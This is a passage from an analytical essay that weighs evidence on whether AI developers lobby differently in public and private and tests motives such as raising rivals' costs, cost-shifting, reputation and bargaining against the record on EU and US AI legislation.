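The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that the experts had come across and shared. The other 75 came from Reuters, which the team chose for its reliability. To find these, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. They narrowed the 24,629 results to 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, picked out 181 by hand and sampled 75 of those.

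Two people read each article separately and recorded every mechanism they saw, with the passage that supported it. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but the initial results show how much the choice of mechanism depends on the reader. For example, one reader saw a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not.

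The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and elusion of law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 per cent of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14 per cent, mostly in disputes over copyright, privacy, competition and labour. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent.

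These percentages come from a collection of news stories, so they don't measure how often companies do these things. Calculating that would require a total, such as the number of meetings Google held with officials in a year, but journalists write about the meetings that leak or cause a row. If Reuters describes five attempts to weaken a law, there may have been no others or hundreds more.

The study's results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Hiring between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The figures differ because the experts had been collecting stories about influence, while Reuters was covering summits, lawsuits and product launches. The team's search also kept titles containing "antitrust" and the names of large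 companies, which probably helps explain why lawbreaking ranks so high.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their evidence shows that the tactics vary and that governments often repeat the industry's arguments, but it does not show that any particular tactic changed a rule. They also use "capture" more loosely than Wei and colleagues, since an article could count without evidence of a harmful policy.

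### What companies tell regulators

News reports reveal little about the content of lobbying, but public comments reveal more because US agencies usually have to invite them before making a rule and publish what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on AI, which responded to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. It excluded comments shorter than two pages and mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send nearly the same text.

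The study used a language model to find the citations, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. In a test against hand-labelled comments, about a fifth of the model's extractions were wrong, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the real citations.

The researchers tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material and found little sign of it. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. The researchers suggest that companies make the informal case while their associations make the legal one. If so, anyone who reads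 only Google's or Microsoft's own papers will miss part of what the company is asking for.

Companies also resembled other organisations in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

This is useful evidence against one version of the regulatory capture argument, but a citation count is a poor measure of who knows more. When OpenAI tells an agency what an unreleased model can do, it has nothing to cite and the agency cannot easily check the claim. Withholding of information came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews and information overload in only one, so short reference lists are roughly what those experts would have expected.

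Tran and colleagues also call businesses "issue advocates", who try to narrow officials' choices, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who try to widen them. Their data can't support those labels because they did not record what any commenter wanted, and a campaign group can cite fifty varied sources for a single demand. The study also can't show what AI developers say in private, because the comments are public and the business category includes companies that only use AI.

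*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies can use safety and privacy techniques to avoid or shape regulation. Its best example is the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that the science of such tests was "nascent" and needed investment. In 2024, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in a letter about California's SB 1047 that this immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". But both companies' voluntary safety policies rely on the same kind of test to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's policy describes the results as "strong evidence".

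It makes sense to put immature tests in company policy first, because a company can replace a bad test next month, while a legislature may take years. This argument weakens as the tests improve. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress to make evaluations compulsory, so at least these two companies did not treat immaturity as a permanent reason to keep tests out of law.

Yew and Judge also found an early example from Brussels in Google's 2021 response to the Commission's consultation on the AI Act. Google said that some privacy techniques would make it difficult to comply with the Act's data rules, because the company would never handle the data directly. It also asked for open-source software to be exempt from the Act, which now exempts much of it. Many others wanted an exemption too, so this doesn't show that Google caused it.

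The paper catalogues examples that fit its argument rather than drawing a sample. It doesn't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and it doesn't look for cases where a company used safety research to support a binding rule. It can therefore show that companies use these arguments, but not how often they do or whether they believe them.

### Company-by-company tallies

Two tallies from 2025 compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, which had taken part in the EU debate on general-purpose AI, published a sheet in July covering Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, but not Microsoft. It briefly describes each company's lobbying on the EU AI Act, US state bills and preemption, based mostly on news articles and public letters, and doesn't assign scores. Nine of the 21 entries are marked as having no public information available, which could mean that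 the company didn't lobby or that nobody found out.

The entry on OpenAI and the EU is unreliable. According to the entry, in 2023 the company opposed strict duties for models "like GPT-4", tried to delay transparency requirements and sought to limit its liability. The entry cites two news articles about OpenAI's white paper, but that paper dates from September 2022 and is about GPT-3, and in it OpenAI doesn't request a delay to transparency rules or a limit on liability. The sheet also lists trade groups' opposition to New York's RAISE Act under Google and Meta, though companies don't always agree with their trade groups.

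The Future of Life Institute's November update, *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), records that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while saying it would prefer federal rules, and notes that this departed from the company's earlier support for state action. Both positions were public, so the tally shows a change over time but does not reveal a private request.

The other tally is *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author also keeps a page on company advocacy for the website AI Lab Watch. The post sorts companies by whether they supported or opposed each measure, again without scores, and concludes that all the US frontier companies oppose strong regulation to varying degrees. The author suspects that they are even more hostile in private than in public, but says this is only an impression because the post uses only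 public information. The post also says that the companies seem to have avoided publicly opposing the EU's rules. This is wrong about Microsoft, which opposed a section on general-purpose AI in an open letter.

The tallies differ on Anthropic's position on SB 1047. Amodei wrote to California's governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute calls this cautious support, while the forum post counts Anthropic as neutral and says people have read too much into the letter. Both readings are defensible, so a comparison of public and private positions will need rules for classifying ambiguous statements before scoring begins.

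### How a study could measure the gap

None of these researchers compares one firm's public and private statements on the same provision, though some have examined one side closely. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six hearings of Blumenthal's subcommittee from 2023 and 2024, statement by statement, to identify the dominant ideas about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory has collected many of the private papers but doesn't score them.

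The think tank InfluenceMap offers a model from climate policy, where it scores the lobbying of about 600 companies and 300 industry groups. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, staff fill in a grid for each company, with policy questions as rows and types of source as columns. The sources include websites, executives' statements, and comments to regulators, some of which InfluenceMap gets through freedom-of-information requests. Each piece of evidence gets a score from +2, for strong support or a request to go further, to −2, for opposition. A company that supports a policy but attaches conditions that would weaken it gets −1. Because the grid separates evidence by source, it can show when a company's public relations differ from its messages to officials.

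InfluenceMap's method would need three changes to work for AI, including a different benchmark. InfluenceMap compares companies' positions with the findings of the UN's climate science panel or with official proposals. AI has no equivalent of the panel, so researchers would have to use the text of a bill. The lack of a scientific benchmark matters less for measuring the gap between a firm's public and private statements than for ranking companies, because researchers would compare both statements with the same bill, whether or not it was a good one.

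Researchers would also have to keep public and private scores separate. InfluenceMap combines scores from different sources into an overall score, so a company with +2 in public and −2 in private could look the same as one that was neutral in both. When InfluenceMap lacks one type of evidence, it redistributes that weight across the other sources. Studies of AI companies should instead record missing private documents as missing, because otherwise a firm that lobbies only by phone, leaving no documents, would seem consistent.

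The study could then work like this:

1. Choose the provisions before reading the documents, so that nobody can pick only those that show a gap.
2. For each firm, find a public and a private statement about the same provision, covering the same kind of model and made within about six months of each other.
3. Remove the firm's name and any sign of whether the statement was public, then have two people score it separately and publish how often they agreed.
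4. Leave out statements too vague to score, such as a general welcome for regulation, but report how many there were.
5. Subtract the private score from the public one.

A positive result would mean the firm was more supportive in public than in private. The table applies the scale to four cases. The scores are illustrative, and other readers might reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Firm and provision | Public | Private | Gap | Weakness of the match |
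|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, labelling of AI output | +1 | +1 | 0 | The statements were eight months apart |
| Google, compulsory outside testing | −1 | −2 | 1 | The public comment was about audits in general |
| Microsoft, testing by outside experts | +1 | −2 | 3 | Smith was discussing only frontier models |
| Anthropic, standards for evaluators | +2 | −2 | 4 | The private text is an early draft that someone chose to leak |

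Microsoft's public position scores +1 rather than +2 because Smith said only that a licence "might" require outside experts. A strict researcher applying the matching rule would exclude both Microsoft's and OpenAI's cases. Anthropic's case is the best match of the four, but it relies on a leaked draft. Leaks are a poor basis for comparing companies because people rarely leak drafts that agree with a company's public statements.

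A full study would therefore do better to start in Brussels, where researchers can request every paper a firm sent to the Commission on a given subject. They could compare those papers with the firm's public statements in Europe at the time, which would also avoid comparing what the firm asked of different governments. The American half would have much less evidence, because researchers can't make such requests to Congress. In both places, the study would miss undisclosed meetings, a limit that InfluenceMap accepts for its climate scores.

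The study would also need a comparison group, such as campaign groups or carmakers. They may show a gap too, because private papers are usually more detailed than speeches and detail tends to bring out objections. If the average gap were 1 for both the comparison group and the AI companies, the companies would be behaving like ordinary lobbyists. Their public support for regulation would deserve much less trust if their average were 3 and the comparison group's were still 1.

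## Which motives could explain the gap, and how well does each fit?

A wish to shift costs onto other companies best explains the main EU request. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google asked for lighter duties on developers like themselves, so the request fits least well with the motive critics most often allege, a wish to burden competitors. That motive fits the 2023 licensing proposals better, though not as well as critics tend to assume. Honest disagreement and political bargaining can explain some of the remaining gap.

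Each of the five explanations below makes a prediction that the record could contradict.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | The firm wants strict rules in private too, especially rules that competitors would find harder to meet | Private requests for lighter duties on itself, or for exemptions that help smaller competitors |
| Shifting costs | The firm accepts regulation but wants its customers to do the work | Requests for duties on developers like itself |
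| Reputation and delay | Support is warm while rules are vague or distant, and cools when a strict bill might pass | Support for a strict bill that could soon become law |
| Sincere disagreement about design | The firm argues the same way in public and in private, and accepts costly rules of the kind it prefers | Positions that follow the firm's interests when the technology points the other way |
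| Organisation and bargaining | Executives and lobbyists want different things, or the firm gives way in private only where votes require it | Concessions that nobody needed |

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies lack the government's power to coerce people, so an industry with enough political influence will try to use that power. Stigler expected such an industry to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, since subsidies would attract newcomers who would share the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

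Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. The older tactic is to sell below cost until competitors go bankrupt, but a large firm then loses money faster than its smaller rivals. Raising their costs avoids those losses and can be profitable even if every competitor survives, provided the price the dominant firm can charge rises by more than its own average cost. If a new standard adds $2 per unit to the small firms' costs and 50 cents to the dominant firm's, and the market price rises by $1, the dominant firm earns 50 cents more per unit even if it gains no customers. Salop and Scheffman mention compulsory product standards as a way to exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm promoting them.

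Many of the costs of complying with AI rules are fixed: they don't grow with sales. A company needs roughly the same lawyers and testers to produce a risk report whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If a rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend half and would probably close or never start.

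Fewer competitors can be worth more to the large firm than the $10 million. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (2015) shows that this can hold in many models of competition, even when the firm's own fixed costs rise at least as much as its rivals'. Some evidence suggests that regulation works this way in practice. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, estimated the compliance costs of significant US regulations from 1970 to 2018 and found that rising costs reduced sales and profitability at small firms and increased them at large ones. These results don't show that the large firms asked for the rules.

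A threshold reverses the effect for the smallest companies. The table adds a third imaginary developer, a challenger with $600 million in revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if it covers only revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | $10 million, or 0.1 per cent of revenue | $10 million, or 0.1 per cent |
| Challenger | $600 million | $10 million, or 1.7 per cent | $10 million, or 1.7 per cent |
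| Small | $20 million | $10 million, or 50 per cent | Nothing |

The threshold gives the small developer an advantage over the large one that it would not have if there were no rule. The challenger is still worse off than the large developer, but 1.7 per cent of revenue is unlikely to ruin it.

Critics often accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. When he argued in 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the libertarian magazine Reason accused him of asking the government to obstruct his rivals. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly called his strategy regulatory capture, as Fortune's AI editor Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.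 He noted that many of the rules it has supported have thresholds that exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or limit the rules to the most advanced models.

That is a good answer to the simple version of the charge, and Anthropic's June framework does contain such a threshold. It is a weaker answer when applied to the challenger, the kind of company most likely to take Anthropic's customers. Stigler's theory also allows for exemptions, because small firms have votes and sympathy. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Large companies might accept generous treatment of the smallest firms in exchange for a rule that holds back mid-sized ones.

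But $10 million is a small sum for a frontier AI company, equal to 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget. Vipra and Korinek (2023) find in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the cost of computing power and the shortage of skilled engineers already keep most companies from building frontier models, while competition is intense among less capable ones. A threshold set at the frontier would exempt the market for those less capable models, where compliance costs could do the most damage.

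The firms' lobbying in Brussels is a larger problem for this explanation. OpenAI's proposed exemption was open to any developer of a general-purpose system, so it would also have saved money for Google and for European start-ups such as Aleph Alpha. A firm that wanted to burden its rivals would have defended the high-risk duties, because it could afford them more easily. It might have complained about the duties in public for appearances, but it would not have sent officials replacement wording that made them lighter for everyone.

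California's SB 1047, the 2024 safety bill, is awkward for the charge too. Many opponents called the bill an attempt at capture by the big AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, points out with some amusement. Amodei, who was negotiating over the bill at the time, recalled in a December 2026 post on X that the large companies disliked it far more than they disliked legislation in general. (The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the whole post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).)

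A defender of the capture theory could answer that SB 1047 relied partly on legal liability. A company can pay for a licence and owe nothing more until renewal, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe could cost a large company far more than a small one could ever pay. So a firm might oppose SB 1047 and still want licences to keep competitors out.

### Do the licensing proposals fit better?

Licensing proposals fit the motive of limiting competition, because a licence controls who may enter a market, and Stigler expected industries to seek that control. Sacks objects that an AI regulator would make models wait in long queues for testing and approval. Waiting is harder for a newcomer, because an established company can earn money from the models it already sells. Smith's plan would also have favoured cloud businesses that could get a licence, and Microsoft runs one of the largest. Duties that continue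 after release, such as monitoring, are difficult to meet for developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

Vipra and Korinek argue that proposals like these help established companies regardless of intent. They also mention that Pichai praised the EU's data protection law as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts thought he liked it because Google could afford to comply while smaller companies struggled to.

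This explanation has several problems, though. Salop and Scheffman's strategy works only if rivals' costs rise by more than one's own. Altman told the Senate that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. OpenAI's closest rivals in 2023 had plenty of lawyers, so regulation may not have raised their costs more than OpenAI's. If a licence depends on what a model can do, the leading developer also reaches the threshold first, so OpenAI would have been waiting for approval while its competitors caught up.

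OpenAI's later conduct fits this theory even less well. The company grew enormously after 2023, so if licences protected its position, Altman had more to gain from them in 2025 than before. Instead, he told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous. He may still have been protecting OpenAI's position if DeepSeek had changed which rivals mattered, since American licences would slow OpenAI but not developers in China. But if support for licences and opposition to them both count as evidence of the same motive, neither is strong evidence.

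*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) offers a subtler version of the charge, in which selfish and public-spirited people want the same law. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed draft regulations for the government in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they gain customers when legal sellers are closed.

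In the AI version, people worried about catastrophe are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The May 2023 hearing roughly fit this pattern, since Marcus and Altman both asked for a new agency. But bootleggers have to want the law, and the alliance broke down over SB 1047, a strict bill that safety groups campaigned for and three of the large developers campaigned against. In Brussels, too, the firms tried to avoid duties that campaigners wanted them to have.

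### Shifting costs

Vipra and Korinek write that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the EU to put the burden of regulation on "downstream providers rather than on model providers". They rely on Corporate Europe Observatory's research and don't confirm the claim independently, but the papers that the firms sent to officials support it. If a company built a CV-screening tool on GPT-3, for example, the firms wanted that company to be responsible for the tool.

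Shifting costs to others explains the main request very well but OpenAI's other requests only partly. An exception for safety updates would have removed a cost without shifting it to anyone else. Relying on transparency rules for human-like text would have replaced heavy duties with light ones. Narrowing the list of sensitive uses in employment and education would mostly have helped OpenAI's customers. All four requests would have made GPT-3 cheaper to sell or to build on, so shifting costs seems to have been one part of an ordinary effort to keep costs down.

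A developer that passes a cost to its customers still bears some of it. Suppose a thorough bias check of a model costs the developer $1 million. If the law instead makes 200 customers do their own checks at $50,000 each, they spend $10 million in total and probably do them less well, because none of them can see the training data. Some will buy less or look for another supplier. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore prefer to do the check itself and charge for it.

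Passing on the duty is more attractive to a developer when its customers can't easily leave, and Vipra and Korinek note that businesses built on one company's model may find it hard to switch. It is also more attractive if the developer worries more about legal responsibility than about the cost of testing. The developer knows what a $1 million test will cost, but not what it would cost to answer to regulators for every use a customer might invent.

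Google and Microsoft could also have wanted to shift costs to raise their rivals' costs. Both companies sell finished products that contain AI models. A Google product team can ask a colleague how a Google model was trained, but an independent software company has to negotiate for the same information. Salop and Scheffman describe a similar tactic, in which a firm that sells an input raises its price for customers that compete with the firm's own finished products. None of the released documents shows that either firm had this motive, and OpenAI had little reason to have it in 2022, when it mainly sold access to its models.

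This explanation only partly fits the American record. Altman and Smith asked Congress to impose licences, tests and audits on developers, and OpenAI's and Google's 2026 plans also put most of the work on developers. OpenAI even supported the European Parliament's separate category for foundation models, which came with duties it could not pass on to its customers. A firm that only wanted to move costs downstream would have asked Congress to regulate uses of AI and not the models, which is roughly what Google did in 2023.

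### Reputation and delay

A chief executive who tells senators that AI needs regulation gets good publicity without having to change anything immediately. If the firm's lobbyists then object to each specific proposal, the firm can appear responsible while avoiding the costs of regulation. Unlike the previous explanation, this one accounts for both the public support for regulation in Washington and the requests in Brussels.

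This motive fits Altman's record quite well. The licences he proposed might not have covered any model OpenAI was selling, and he turned against prior approval after the administration turned against regulation. The motive also fits Google's request that the EU leave much of the detail on advanced models to a code of practice, because codes take time to write and companies can help write them.

A weak law can also make a strong one less likely. Discussing Anthropic's leaked draft, Hashim argued that if Congress passed a modest bill, many members would consider the problem solved. In his view, the draft read as if the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

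Other evidence counts against the reputation motive. Altman went beyond welcoming regulation in general and agreed that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence. Anthropic supports the frequent outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, which OpenAI and Google oppose. A company that wanted only a good reputation could have praised the bill's aims and asked for a yearly review. The evaluations may add little work for Anthropic because it already does something similar, or it may expect the bill to fail. Even so, this kind of support should be rare if companies want only a good reputation.

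Warning people about AI is also an odd way to win goodwill. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker complains Amodei has helped turn the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres. Amodei doesn't think the warnings are the main cause. He attributes the public's mood to distrust of AI companies, which haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. But if Baker is even partly right, the warnings that gave Anthropic its reputation for caution have hurt the industry, including Anthropic.

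Delay is an especially hard motive to identify. A firm would have called the tests for dangerous capabilities immature whether it wanted to put off regulation for as long as possible or wanted the tests to work before the law relied on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later support for compulsory evaluations favours the second explanation.

### Sincere disagreement about design

The firms say they want good rules and object to bad ones. This is plausible for the EU requests, since someone with no money at stake could have agreed with most of them. Microsoft and Google also argued much of their case in public. If the firms had been hiding their real views, most of their private arguments would probably have differed more from their public ones.

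The explanation fits poorly when positions change in the opposite direction from what it implies, as OpenAI's did when it gave up on licences while its models grew more capable. It also does not easily explain why Microsoft treated outside experts so differently in Washington and Brussels.

Amodei gives another example in his December post. Critics want the government to have broad power to block models, while Anthropic's draft would have required it to go to court. He admits that Anthropic's position looks like a company protecting itself. But he argues that an agency that can block whatever it likes never has to develop a disciplined procedure and may end up approving things too easily, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to work carefully. Anthropic's rule may therefore turn out to be stricter, even though it sounds more lenient. He thinks Anthropic's experience training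 and releasing models helps it foresee such effects, though he accepts that the company isn't free of bias.

The argument has some merit, but the history that Stigler collected suggests a different danger. The Civil Aeronautics Board had wide discretion over new airlines and used it to turn them all away for more than thirty years, which benefited existing airlines. If an AI regulator behaved like that, the problem would be favouritism more than laxity. A court procedure might also reduce favouritism, so Amodei could be right about the remedy for a reason he doesn't give. But a court can require careful evidence without requiring the danger to be imminent, and the imminence requirement narrowed the government's power more than any other feature of the draft.

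### Organisation and bargaining

A large company's public statements and private lobbying may drift apart without anybody intending to deceive, because different people handle them without following a single plan. The chief executive gives speeches, while the lobbyists spend their days with legislators who want things changed.

Only Anthropic's case offers direct evidence of this, and it comes from Amodei. He has said that he never read the leaked draft. According to 凤凰网's translation, he also says that he told his team to write it to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework and not just posturing in public. He regrets that the team made the text look like a complete proposal. So the lobbyists were following his instructions, and the gap came from the details he left to them. Such a division doesn't explain much about OpenAI, because Altman himself repeated the white paper's main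 complaint in London.

Bargaining could produce a gap even in a united company. Safety work costs money and time, and a developer that does it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition can push developers to skimp on safety research. They also note that Altman worried that other companies wouldn't follow OpenAI's standards, and wanted the law to impose those standards. A firm in this position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, but accept a weaker one in private because it's the best that can pass.

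Amodei says Anthropic concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral about it. He says he spent hours a day on the text for several weeks, drafted alternative structures for the bill himself, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to weaken it further. He gives a similar account of SB 53, saying that Anthropic had drafted something stronger but the bill's authors needed another large company to be at least neutral.

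This is a believable account of how legislation gets made, and it fits Anthropic's eventual cautious support for SB 1047. But it is one participant's memory of conversations that nobody else can check, and parts of the post are too generous to Anthropic. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support tests and audits that could block a release, which overlooks the licences that Altman and Smith had requested in 2023. He also says that what Anthropic publishes has not differed from what it advocates elsewhere, right after conceding that the draft went too far in overriding state law.

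Bargaining explains the leaked draft only in part. It can account for the preemption clause, but not for the missing standards for evaluators.

Bargaining explains almost none of the gap in Brussels, because the AI Act would have bound every developer that sold in the EU. A firm that mainly worried about careless competitors undercutting it should have welcomed these common duties, unless it thought they were the wrong ones. In that case, its objection would be to the law's design.

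### Company policy work as ordinary lobbying

Some people in AI safety think these distinctions give the companies too much credit. They argue that an AI developer's policy work is corporate lobbying and that officials should read it as they would a paper from an oil company. Only investors and large technology companies can fund the training of a frontier model, and they want a return. A developer that let safety get in the way of profit would lose that funding to one that didn't, so even a company founded for the sake of safety has to behave like the others.

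The gap can arise even if everyone involved is honest. Executives can veto a proposal that would hurt the business, and employees learn which ideas aren't worth raising. People who can't accept this leave. Those who remain may believe everything in the resulting policy paper, but it will still contain no proposal that seriously threatens the company's products.

This is sensible advice for officials. A civil servant who received OpenAI's white paper in 2022 should have asked what it left out and who would pay for each change, however idealistic the people who wrote it were. It is less useful as an account of what the companies want, because it doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all need investors' money, but they disagree about the Massachusetts bill. If we explain this by saying that each is maximising profit in its own way, with Anthropic selling caution to customers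 who value it, the theory becomes compatible with almost anything a company might do. It then wouldn't help an official predict which company will support the next bill.

### Inferring motives from conduct

Stigler faced the same problem with his best-known evidence. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, and he found looser limits in states where the average railway journey was long. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he inferred that railways had used the law against a competitor wherever they felt threatened. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, suggests that railway journeys may be long where few people live. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such places, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have passed the same laws.

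The EU requests are ambiguous for the same reason. A request is evidence for one motive over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trying to cut its costs would ask for lighter high-risk duties 95 per cent of the time, and one that honestly considered the duties badly designed would ask 80 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of cost-cutting only from 50 to 54 per cent after reading the request.

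Opposition to SB 1047 is more informative about whether a firm wants to raise its rivals' costs. If a developer with that motive would oppose such a bill 10 times out of 100, and a developer without it 60 times, a reader who started at 50 per cent should lower their estimate that the firm has the motive to about 14 per cent. The most useful cases are those where a firm's interest and its stated beliefs would lead it to take different positions, such as a strict rule that would cost the firm money without hurting its rivals more. Such cases are rare, partly because companies choose which bills to take a position on.

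A firm can also have more than one motive. Microsoft could have believed that responsibility belongs with whoever decides how an AI system is used, and also have been pleased that this position saved it money. The belief may have come from the financial interest, since people more easily accept arguments that suit their employer. No document could show how much each motive contributed, and the people involved may not know.

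Officials can judge a proposal without knowing why a company made it. OpenAI had a financial interest in removing the clause that would have punished developers for studying misuse, but it was also right that the clause was bad. Railways had a selfish reason to want weight limits on trucks, but heavy trucks did damage poor roads. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict when a rule can serve both.

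A rule with real benefits can also protect large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. Kahn compares this to restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few of their customers would want to abolish the rules. The equivalent questions for an AI rule are how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost companies of different sizes, and whether a threshold or a different division of duties would achieve its purpose with less damage to competition.
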